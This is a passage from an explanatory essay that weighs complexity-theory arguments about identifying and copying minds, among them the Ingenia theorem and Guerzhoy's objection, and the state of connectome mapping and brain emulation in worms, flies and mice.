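Some circuits can be identified in more detail. *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* (2021) reports a method that can accurately recover the details of nonlinear circuits. The researchers hope to extend to other brain regions the kind of understanding biologists already have of the retina. But all these tests concern how a circuit processes information. Identifying a learning rule also requires knowing how the circuit's connections change with experience.

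A stricter test would be to predict the results of experiments not yet done. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part performs, then working out which quantities a disturbance should change and which it should not. Another test is to build the proposed algorithm and train it on the same experience as an animal. After seeing an object against only one background, a program with the chick's learning algorithm should recognise the object against a new background but, like chicks, fail to recognise a line drawing of it.

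Passing the test would not prove that chicks use the same algorithm, because a different one might produce the same behaviour. Neuroscientists would need more evidence to identify the chicks' algorithm, but engineers could recognise a useful algorithm by what it lets a machine do, since AI needs only the brain's mechanism or an equivalent.

A failed test is harder to interpret. Backpropagation became popular in 1986, but it did not transform image recognition until 2012, when researchers had much faster chips and over a million labelled photographs. Someone who tested it on 1990 computers could reasonably have concluded that it was the wrong algorithm. The brain's learning rule might likewise already have been published, then dismissed after a small trial or never tried at scale.

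## Proofs about the difficulty of identifying and copying minds

Neuroscience's usual methods recovered little about how a simple microprocessor works, but a better method might have done well. A few researchers have asked whether any method could work, including those not yet invented. They have proved theorems about identifying how a circuit works and about building a machine that behaves like a person. If these theorems applied to real brains, human-like AI would be slow to arrive whether or not it was missing a brain mechanism.

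### How computer scientists measure difficulty

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. A problem with no such algorithm is intractable.

A standard example is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with a list of variables that can be on or off and constraints that each mention three of them, such as "A is on, or B is off, or C is on". The task is to find a setting that satisfies every constraint. Checking a proposed solution is quick, but 100 variables have $2^{100}$ possible settings, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Better algorithms skip most of this work, but nobody has found one that takes polynomial time on every puzzle.

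NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Researchers usually prove that a problem is NP-hard by reduction, which means showing how to translate a known NP-hard problem into the new one, so that a fast solution to the new one would also solve the old one. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) informally describes the P versus NP question as whether everything efficiently verifiable is also efficiently computable. Most computer scientists think the answer is no, and so treat NP-hard problems as intractable, but nobody has proved it.

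A problem is undecidable if no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that determining whether a given program will eventually stop is undecidable. Suppose a program H could always determine this correctly. Then someone could write a second program that runs H on the second program's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H predicts that it will stop and stopping otherwise. H would be wrong about that program, so H cannot exist.

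NP-hardness and undecidability are usually worst-case results. They show that no algorithm handles every input well, but many inputs may still be easy. For example, a computer can solve the logic puzzle quickly at any size if each constraint involves only two variables. An algorithm's growth rate also doesn't determine how many steps it takes at a particular size. At $n = 10{,}000$, an algorithm that takes $1.001^n$ steps needs only about 22,000, while one that takes $n^{10}$ steps needs $10^{40}$, although only the second runs in polynomial time.

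### Reverse engineering as the ability to intervene

Proving that nobody can reverse engineer a brain requires a definition of reverse engineering. Gurushankar and Grover (2021), in *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit*, started from Lazebnik's idea that someone who understands a radio can fix it. They also had medicine in mind, since surgeons already implant electrodes to treat severe depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder and would like to use as few sites as possible.

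Their definition goes as follows:

1. A circuit is a set of nodes joined by one-way links. Each node stores a symbol, and at every time step it computes a new one from its own symbol, those of the nodes that feed it, and any outside input.
2. An intervention changes the function that one node computes at one moment.
3. The researcher receives a complete description of the circuit and a list of target behaviours.
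4. The researcher has to produce a program, at most $M$ bits long, that takes any target on the list and outputs the smallest set of interventions that achieves it, or reports that no set of $L$ or fewer will do. The program may try out up to $Q$ sets of interventions on the circuit.

The limit on the program's length prevents the researcher from storing a table of every possible intervention and its result. Gurushankar and Grover think of understanding as a kind of compression, in which a short description is enough to control the system.

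They proved that if the nodes can store infinitely many different symbols, no algorithm can do this for every circuit without making trials on it, even with no limit on the program's length. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

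*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof of Rice's theorem, which relies on the halting problem being undecidable. Suppose we had a reliable test for whether a program sorts lists correctly. To find out whether some program $x$ stops, we could write a new program that first runs $x$ and then sorts a list, and apply the test to it. The new program sorts correctly if $x$ stops, and otherwise never reaches the sorting step. We could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

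Gurushankar and Grover connect this to circuits by noting that the smallest set of interventions needed to produce a target behaviour is empty exactly when the circuit already has that behaviour. A general method of reverse engineering would therefore also be a general test for the behaviour, and by Rice's theorem, no such test can exist. They found the same result for two other definitions of reverse engineering, one of which only requires the researcher to determine whether a given node ever becomes active.

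The theorem doesn't rely on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption about difficulty, but it does require the infinite set of symbols, which lets a node store a fraction with unlimited precision and lets the circuits imitate any computer program. Gurushankar and Grover point out that the problem becomes decidable if the set is finite. The finite case seems a better model of a brain, because real neurons are noisy and can hold only a limited amount of information.

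In the finite case, an algorithm can be guaranteed to finish and still take too long to be practical. If each of the 302 neurons in *C. elegans* could only be on or off, the worm's nervous system would have $2^{302}$, or about $8 \times 10^{90}$, possible states, far too many to check one by one. Gurushankar and Grover do not determine how quickly the difficulty grows with the size of the circuit.

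### Circuits that Gurushankar and Grover could solve

Structure can make a circuit far easier to reverse engineer than the general theorem suggests. In one of Gurushankar and Grover's examples, the nodes form an $N \times N$ grid, and a message travels along the diagonal from one corner to the other. The goal is to redirect the message to any chosen node. Sending it to the node in column $i$ and row $j$ takes changes to $|i-j|$ nodes that link that node to the diagonal, so reaching column 5, row 2 takes three interventions. The program needs to store only the two coordinates and a fixed set of instructions, even if the grid has a million nodes.

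Another example is the circuit for the fast Fourier transform, which separates a signal into frequencies. The goal is to change a chosen set of outputs by altering one node. A node one layer before the outputs influences two of them, and this number doubles with each layer further back. A single intervention can therefore work only if the number of chosen outputs is a power of two. To change four outputs, the program goes back two layers from any one of them and tests the node there.

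These examples are easy because the researcher knows exactly what each node does and how the nodes connect. Gurushankar and Grover argue that neuroscientists are far from knowing this much about even the brain's reward network, which they have studied for decades. One part of it, the nucleus accumbens, contains a "hotspot" that increases responses to reward and a "coldspot" that reduces them. Suppose the nucleus accumbens sends signals to two areas of the cortex, and the signal to the first is the hotspot's activity minus the coldspot's. The signal to the second could be the same difference, or the hotspot's activity divided by the coldspot's. In both cases the coldspot lowers the signal, so a researcher who measured only the direction of the effect could not distinguish between them.

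The treatment would differ, however. If the hotspot's activity is 10 and a doctor wants both areas to receive 6, setting the coldspot's activity to 4 is enough if both signals are differences. If the second signal is a ratio, the doctor needs two interventions, because the copy of the coldspot's signal used for the first has to be 4 and the copy used for the second has to be about 1.67. The doctor therefore needs to know the function each part computes, as well as what it encourages or suppresses.

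### Searching for theories and circuits

Neuroscientists also need theories to test, and Patricia Rich and colleagues argued in *How hard is cognitive science?* (2021) that theories are hard to produce. Their reasoning was that "cognitive science is itself a cognitive activity", so if thinking is computation, the limits on computation also apply to scientists. Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, cite the paper as proof that generating theories is intractable. They conclude that no procedure can efficiently and reliably explain abilities such as reasoning or planning. They say scientists therefore have to propose theories that are often badly wrong and then analyse how much each one can explain.

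Minds are hard to identify and copy partly because more than one theory always fits the data. For example, a box with ten switches and a lamp has 1,024 switch settings. After someone has tried 1,000 of them, $2^{24}$, or nearly 17 million, rules still fit the results, because the lamp could be on or off for each of the 24 remaining settings. Many algorithms can also compute the same rule, just as many can sort a list.

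Even when many theories fit the 1,000 results, finding one is easy, because a rule that lists those results and gives "off" for every other case will fit. The search becomes hard when the rule must also be short, as a useful explanation should be. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that a problem of this kind, deciding whether a short program can account for a set of examples, is NP-hard.

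This still allows for success in particular cases. Neuroscientists have explained the reflex that steadies the eyes and found a good candidate for the equation behind dopamine signals, even though there may be no efficient procedure for finding every theory of that kind. Van Rooij and Guest themselves recommend slow theoretical work, which implies that they think understanding is possible.

Researchers who study artificial networks often face a similar search, for the smallest set of parts that produces some behaviour on its own. A network with 1,000 parts has $2^{1000}$ possible sets, about $10^{301}$, so nobody can test them all. Vilas and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Federico Adolfi and others, warn that explaining large models neuron by neuron may not be computationally feasible.

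The difficulty depends partly on what counts as a part. Some accounts of how language models recall facts treat whole sub-modules as the parts and ignore the neurons inside them. Twenty such parts can form only about a million sets, which a computer can test one by one. But a large part may do several jobs at once, which makes the explanation less informative. Researchers have also found induction heads and other circuits without searching every combination, because they had a good guess about what to look for.

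### The Ingenia theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that copying a mind, which might be easier than explaining it, is also intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a human-like AI on examples of human behaviour. Dr. Ingenia has data without errors or bias, and can use any learning method, present or future. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a kind of computation, so an algorithm that behaves like a person exists.

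The examples are pairs $(s, b)$ of a situation and a behaviour, drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A string of $n$ bits describes each situation. Out of a finite set $B$ of possible behaviours, those in the smaller set $B_s$ are ones that people might show in situation $s$. The AI-by-Learning problem is to find a program of length at most $K$ for an algorithm whose share of human-like responses, $p$, satisfies

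$$p \ge c + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $c$ is the size of $B_s$ divided by the size of $B$, which is how often random choice would produce a human-like behaviour, and $\epsilon(n)$ is the required improvement over chance. This improvement can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. For example, if half of all behaviours are human-like, $n$ is 100 and $\epsilon(n) = 1/n^2$, the algorithm has to produce a human-like behaviour 50.01% of the time. The learning method may also fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

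The proof reduces another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, to this one. In Perfect-vs-Chance, each example is a string of $n$ bits with a label of 0 or 1, and one of two things is guaranteed to be true. Either some efficient program of length at most $k$ predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does better than

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2^{n^{1-\delta}}}$$

where $\delta$ is a constant between 0 and 1. This is barely better than tossing a coin. The task is to work out which of the two is true. It sounds easy, since the possibilities are so far apart, but van Rooij and colleagues show that it is intractable by citing Hirahara's result.

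Now suppose someone had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. It could solve Perfect-vs-Chance in four steps:

1. Treat the strings of bits as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set $K = k$.
2. Run the learning method many times.
3. Test each resulting algorithm on new examples and keep the best one.
4. If it does clearly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

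If a perfect program exists, the method will very probably find a program that does better than chance in one of its runs; otherwise, there is no such program to find. Every step takes polynomial time, so a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI-by-Learning is too, a result they call the Ingenia theorem.

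Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems may look human-like but are "decoys" that careful tests will expose, because their errors cannot stay small as situations become more complex. They extend this conclusion to individual abilities such as language and perception. They also argue that engineers cannot build a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make and assemble the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

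### Guerzhoy's objection

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof concerns the wrong distribution. In the informal argument, $\mathcal{D}$ describes how people behave, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from efficiently. The method in the first step above therefore has to learn labels that need not relate to people. A method could work very well on human behaviour and fail on these labels. It would then not help with Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

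Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels of photographs in ImageNet. The proof uses no facts about people, so it would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones by their average brightness, which is trivial.

The proof establishes that no efficient method can learn every pattern that an efficient program could produce. Computer scientists have known this in general terms since the 1980s. Some patterns are hard to learn by design, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that hash functions lack. People mostly speak in grammatical sentences and move chess pieces according to the rules, and a learner with a suitable inductive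 bias can use these regularities.

The theorem sets a low bar, which adds to the doubt. Suppose a language model chooses among 50,000 tokens, 50 of which would be natural in some context. Random choice would produce a natural one 0.1% of the time, and language models do far better than that on ordinary text. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that the theorem concerns what happens as situations become more complex, and they accept that learning may work in simple ones. But they have not shown at what level of complexity learning stops working, or that this level falls within the range of situations people deal with.

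Guerzhoy considers a way to repair the proof. People with pen and paper can follow complicated algorithms, including ones that encrypt messages, so perhaps human behaviour contains patterns that no machine can learn. But if the data include the person's written steps, the pattern may become easy to learn. If the data omit a secret key, neither a machine nor another person can predict the encrypted message, so the machine's failure would not make it less human-like.

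Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In their 2026 article, van Rooij and Guest restate the theorem without mentioning the objection and write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI", or artificial general intelligence. They add in a footnote that AI may predict or imitate people on narrow tasks. That would fit with the success on ImageNet, but the proof does not distinguish narrow tasks from the rest of human behaviour.

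The objection shows that the argument is not a proof. Even a sound version would apply only to machines that learn to imitate people from examples of human behavior. It would not apply to a machine that learns mathematics by being rewarded for correct proofs, so it would concern human-like AI rather than human-level AI.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many results about the difficulty of other problems assumed the hypothesis and have lost that support.

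The theorems about circuits and minds do not need it, and neither does any other result about finding theories or circuits that rests on NP-hardness. Gurushankar and Grover's result follows from Rice's theorem alone. The Ingenia theorem rests on NP-hardness, and because its reduction uses random samples, it assumes that efficient algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP, even if they use randomness. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, lists this assumption and P ≠ NP as the ones such arguments usually depend on. Neither has been proved or disproved.

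The work needed to solve an NP-hard problem does not necessarily double with each small increase in size, as people often assume. 3-SAT is NP-hard, but Anthropic's refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), gives an algorithm for it whose exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. If an algorithm took $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, for example, a problem of size 100 would need 1,024 steps instead of $2^{100}$. It would still not run in polynomial time, and a problem of size 10,000 would need $2^{100}$ steps. A comparison with the lifetime of the Sun requires an estimate of the number of steps at the size of a human mind, which NP-hardness does not provide.

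### Worst-case theorems and a single brain

Guerzhoy thinks the fact that evolution produced the human brain should trouble anyone who considers minds intractable to produce. If physical processes cannot produce language-using creatures efficiently unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, perhaps hidden by an observation selection effect. Guerzhoy finds it more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP.

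But another possibility fits Guerzhoy's own criticism of the Ingenia theorem better. A problem can be intractable in general but easy in the case that matters. Evolution had to produce only one kind of language-using animal, at one size, and it had a whole planet and several hundred million years of animals with nervous systems in which to do so. It also did not have to solve the AI-by-Learning problem, since natural selection favoured survival and had no examples of human behaviour to copy.

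Children come closer to Dr. Ingenia's task, because they learn much of their behaviour from other people, and they do it in a few years, starting from what a small genome can carry. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns methods that have to work on any distribution. Evolution has had a long time to fit children's learning to the human distribution, which is the only one it has to work on.

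Even if the theorem applied to human behaviour, it would not support the missing-mechanism claim. Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including an exact copy of the brain's own learning rule, so discovering that rule would not make the task tractable. Finding every missing mechanism would still not give engineers a fast way to learn human behaviour from examples.

No theorem of this kind can prove that a single fixed target is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some algorithm behaves like a person. If so, a very short procedure that ignores the data and prints that algorithm will quickly give the right answer every time. Nobody knows what to print, but complexity theory does not measure this ignorance. Undecidability proofs have the same limit, because for any one circuit and a finite list of targets, some program prints the right interventions.

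Engineers could try to find out what to print by studying the brain instead of its behaviour. Someone who recorded a brain's wiring and the properties of its cells would have information that Dr. Ingenia's examples leave out, and would not need to solve the AI-by-Learning problem. Whether that could produce a working copy depends on how much detail microscopes can record and how much a simulation needs.

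## Mapping and simulating whole brains

Neuroscientists have mapped every neuron in a fruit fly's brain, along with more than 50 million connections. If such a map were enough, they could copy a brain into a computer, including its unidentified mechanisms, without first understanding how it works.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation of this kind from a simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the brain by whatever means, while an emulation gives them for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate that person's style, but a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that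 it had none.

### How researchers make a connectome

The standard way to make a connectome destroys the brain:

1. Preserve the brain chemically, so that its fine structure stays in place.
2. Cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick.
3. Photograph every slice with an electron microscope, which can show single synapses.
4. Use software to line up the pictures and trace each neuron from slice to slice.
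5. Proofread the result by separating neurons that the software has wrongly merged and joining fragments that belong together.

Proofreading is expensive because neurons are so long compared with the thickness of a slice. An axon that runs 10 millimetres straight through slices 40 nanometres thick crosses 250,000 of them. If the software has a 99.999% chance of getting each crossing right, it has only about an 8% chance of following the axon to its end without a mistake.

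Better software has made brain maps much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping the first worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae.

A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve its synapses. Light does less damage than an electron beam, so researchers can also label particular molecules. They can give each neuron its own combination of proteins as a barcode, which lets software match two fragments of the same cell across a gap.

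### What the map leaves out

An electron microscope shows where a synapse is and how large it is, but little about its molecules, which affect how strongly it acts and how readily neurons fire. Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues point out in *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* that the fly map specifies the paths by which neurons can affect each other, but not how strongly they do so in a living fly. A wiring diagram therefore leaves much about a circuit's activity undetermined. Prinz and her colleagues simulated lobster stomach circuits that all shared one wiring diagram, and most failed to fire in the right order.

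Neuromodulators are another gap in connectomes, because many of them diffuse between cells instead of following connections that can be traced. A connectome also shows a brain at a single moment. Mapping destroys the brain, so nobody can map the same one before and after it learns something.

If the mechanism AI lacks is a learning rule, a brain simulation built from wiring alone will lack it too. At best, the simulation would retain what the animal had learned before it died, but it could not learn anything new.

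### The worm

In 1986, John White and colleagues described the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 gap junctions, where electric current passes directly between cells. The project took 15 years. The team traced neurons with coloured pens on printed photographs and combined slices from several worms. Researchers now have about ten connectomes, or wiring maps, each from a single worm. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that crawls but cannot yet navigate by smell or learn, both of which real worms can do.

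Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel through this wiring. They engineered worms whose neurons they could activate with light, one at a time, while recording how the others responded. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons across 113 worms, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, the response was consistent enough for them to call the neurons functionally connected.

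Neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to influence each other, but many such pairs showed no sign of influence, and some neurons responded strongly to others with which they had almost no wired connection. Randi and colleagues also built a model from the connectome to predict the size of each response. Its $R^2$ was below 0, meaning that its predictions were worse than giving every pair the average response. Adjusting the strengths and signs of the connections to fit the data helped, but the agreement was still poor.

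Part of the explanation is that worm neurons also communicate by releasing neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift to other cells. A neuron called RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet when the researchers stimulated it, three types of neuron responded that should have stayed quiet according to the model. In mutant worms that could not release peptides normally, these responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way, and some of this signalling took less than a second.

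A later model makes the worm's wiring map look more useful. In *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and colleagues allowed connections only where the worm has synapses and fitted their strengths to the recorded responses. They tested the model on worms they had not used for fitting. Its predictions matched the neurons' responses 92% as well as repeated measurements of those responses matched each other. The model did much worse with a shuffled wiring diagram, and adding connections that are not in the map did not improve it.

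In The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Leifer concludes that "most signaling is happening along the wires". Creamer adds that wireless signals may still be very important for individual connections, and that differences between worms could hide some of these signals.

So the wiring map was essential to a good model, but the strengths of the connections had to come from recordings of living worms. Someone who copied the worm from its wiring alone would also have left out fast peptide signals without noticing. A copy has to include everything that matters, and finding out what matters takes the same kind of experiments neuroscientists use to identify mechanisms. Copying a brain may therefore require more understanding than it first appears to.

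### The fly

The complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, published in October 2024, contains 139,255 neurons, according to the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*. A map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, which drew wide attention in 2026, contains more than 166,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the first of these maps into a working model with very simple neurons. Each neuron's voltage $v$ follows

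$$\tau\,\frac{dv}{dt} = (v_0 - v) + I$$

where $I$ is the input from other neurons, $v_0$ is the resting voltage and $\tau$ sets how fast the voltage leaks back to rest. When $v$ reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. It then raises or lowers the voltage of every neuron it connects to, by an amount proportional to the number of synapses between them. To decide whether a neuron excites or inhibits others, the team used software that infers its chemical transmitter from the microscope pictures.

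Even with so much left out, the model could predict which neurons become active when a fly tastes sugar or has something on its antennae, and it identified pathways behind feeding and grooming. That is better than the worm researchers first managed from wiring, though the test was probably easier because Shiu's team mostly needed to identify the neurons involved in a few inborn behaviours, while Randi's team tried to predict the size of thousands of responses.

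Janne Lappalainen, Jakob Macke and colleagues (2024) found another way to fill in missing connection strengths. Macke told Michigan Public (2024) that wiring shows how information could flow, but not which route it takes. The team built a network with the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system, then trained it by gradient descent to detect motion in videos. Training adjusted the neuron and synapse properties that the wiring map didn't specify. The network's activity matched recordings from real flies across dozens of experiments.

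The method worked because the researchers already knew what the circuit was for. Even with a complete map of the cortex, a team wouldn't know what to train its network to do.

Maps can also help researchers find mechanisms. *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking* (Pugliese, Chou and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit that could produce the rhythm of a walking fly. The researchers found it through simulation, without having to record from every candidate neuron. Such a circuit turns steady input into a repeating output, as the lobster's stomach circuit does.

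### Flies with simulated bodies

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to groom itself and then eating. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced: "We've uploaded a fruit fly." Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. It describes a loop that combines Shiu's brain model with NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints:

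1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the corresponding sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. Two of them control steering and another controls forward speed.
4. Controllers in the body turn these commands into movements, which change what the fly senses.

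The engineers had built in much of the behaviour before they connected the brain. They used controllers already trained to walk like a fly, and they chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron affects the body. The model omits the nerve cord's roughly 15,000 neurons, which turn the brain's commands into leg movements in a real fly. Eon Systems acknowledges that the visual activity in the video is "decorative", with little effect on the simulated fly's behaviour, and that learning, hunger and hormones are largely missing.

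*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script could replace the connectome and the video would look much the same. The script would make the fly groom if it met dust, eat if it met sugar and otherwise walk forward. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* similarly objects that a body that balances and walks by itself can turn even random signals into plausible steps.

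Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her colleagues showed that a simulated body's ability to walk is weak evidence that the brain model controlling it is accurate. They connected a simulated worm connectome to a virtual fly body and trained another network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that a random network connected to NeuroMechFly the way Eon connected its model might walk too. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that Eon's fly was not a full copy and said he might prefer to call it an embodied model.

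The obvious control would be to shuffle the fly's connectome and run the demonstration again, as Creamer and colleagues did with the worm's. If the simulated fly behaved just as well after the shuffle, its behaviour would not be evidence that the brain model was right. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants a stricter test, which would check whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including those that make up the fly's internal compass.

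The male fly's connectome inspired another round of demonstrations in September 2026, in which virtual flies appeared to play Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. Mineault (2026) found in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the demonstrations whose source code he could examine did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been overtrained on one song and made little use of its visual input.

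### The cost of a mouse or human map

In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded from tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse watched videos. Few datasets include both the wiring and the activity of neurons from the same animal, and having both lets researchers test whether they can predict a neuron's behaviour from its connections. But the cube is only 0.2% of a mouse's brain, and people have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons.

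The largest human sample at this resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, or less than a millionth of the brain. Researchers have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, for mapping all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron.

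That estimate may already be too high. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest tracing software cuts the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, at least for samples of around a cubic millimetre. If this held for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall to roughly $400–600 million. Marblestone, whose organisation supports a mapping project called E11 Bio, told Patel that the aim is to reach the low tens of millions. At $10–30 million, the cost would be 14 to 43 cents a neuron.

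A human brain is about a thousand times larger, so even at those prices its map would cost $10 billion to $30 billion. Storing the images is also a problem. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, one cubic millimetre contains $10^{15}$ points. With two bytes per point, images of a 500-cubic-millimetre mouse brain would take up $10^{18}$ bytes, or an exabyte. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain would take up 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes before compression. At the speed of the microscopes in the Wellcome estimate, imaging a human brain would take at least 200,000 microscope-years.

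Running the finished model would be easier. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse brain needs about $10^{14}$ operations a second, which one modern AI chip can perform, and one to two terabytes of memory, which would take four to seven chips. A human brain model with the same memory per neuron would need between 4,500 and 9,000 chips, far fewer than the largest AI data centres contain. Communication between chips would slow the model down, and more realistic neurons would need more computation and memory, but computing power is not the main obstacle.

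The main obstacle is the lack of data from living brains. Researchers can record from about a million neurons in a mouse at once, or a little over 1% of its brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They therefore propose learning the rules by which structure determines activity in worms, flies and young zebrafish, where researchers can measure both, and then applying those rules to a mouse. Experience with the worm suggests that even learning the rules could be hard, and mammals may use mechanisms that the smaller animals lack.

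The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* estimates that capturing the brains of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and bees, might be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars or less. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that human brain emulation is "likely a few decades away".

### Marblestone's case for mapping

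Marblestone thinks AI could benefit from connectomes without a complete brain emulation. He sees a connectome as a huge number of constraints on theories of how the brain learns. For example, neuroscientists don't know whether the prefrontal cortex connects to auditory areas the same way it connects to visual areas. Answering such questions one experiment at a time is very slow, but a single connectome could answer many of them at once.

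Patel objected that researchers still cannot explain language models, even though they can see every weight. Marblestone replied that he only wants to find out about the brain what an engineer knows about a network before training it, such as its architecture, its learning rule and what it will learn to predict. He isn't trying to explain every circuit a brain has learned.

This answers part of the objection. A map could show, for example, whether the cortex has the matching feedback connections that predictive coding requires. But a map of an adult brain may fit several learning rules equally well. Maps are more promising for studying the innate loss and reward functions that Marblestone thinks AI neglects, because genes would have to wire much of that machinery in roughly the same way in every member of a species. Comparing species could then show which circuits go with which instincts.

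He therefore proposes mapping an entire mouse brain, the steering subsystem of a human brain, and the whole brains of several mammals with different social instincts. He thinks a concentrated effort could make real progress, perhaps within ten years, for between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars. He cites genome sequencing as a precedent for falling costs. The first human genome cost about $3 billion, and new methods then cut the price roughly a million-fold in a decade.

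Marblestone also told Patel that the programme would probably matter little to AI if transformative systems arrived within a few years, though he thought they were more likely to take about ten. He therefore argues that mapping could speed up AI if the present approach stalls, which is a weaker claim than that AI cannot advance without mapping.

### What neuroscientists expect

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024, 230 of whom answered every required question. Of the 312, 33 were specialists in how the brain stores memories, and the other 279 had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference. Only 12% of the invited specialists and 7% of the invited conference contributors responded, so people interested in the subject may be over-represented.

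About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly. Respondents disagreed about which details a copy would need. Only 46% thought that someone could in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, even one that included its molecules, and 32% thought it was impossible. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that an emulation based on a perfectly preserved brain could reproduce the animal's long-term memories. The figure rose to 62% if researchers had first recorded the electrical behaviour of that animal's brain cells.

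These doubts matter less for AI than for people who hope to preserve themselves, because a human-like AI would not need any particular person's memories. But an emulation would need a learning rule to form new memories, and neuroscientists cannot yet specify that rule if they cannot agree on what physically changes when a memory forms.

The survey also asked when somebody would first emulate a member of three species. The median answers were:

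| Species | 10% confident by | 50% confident by | 90% confident by |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
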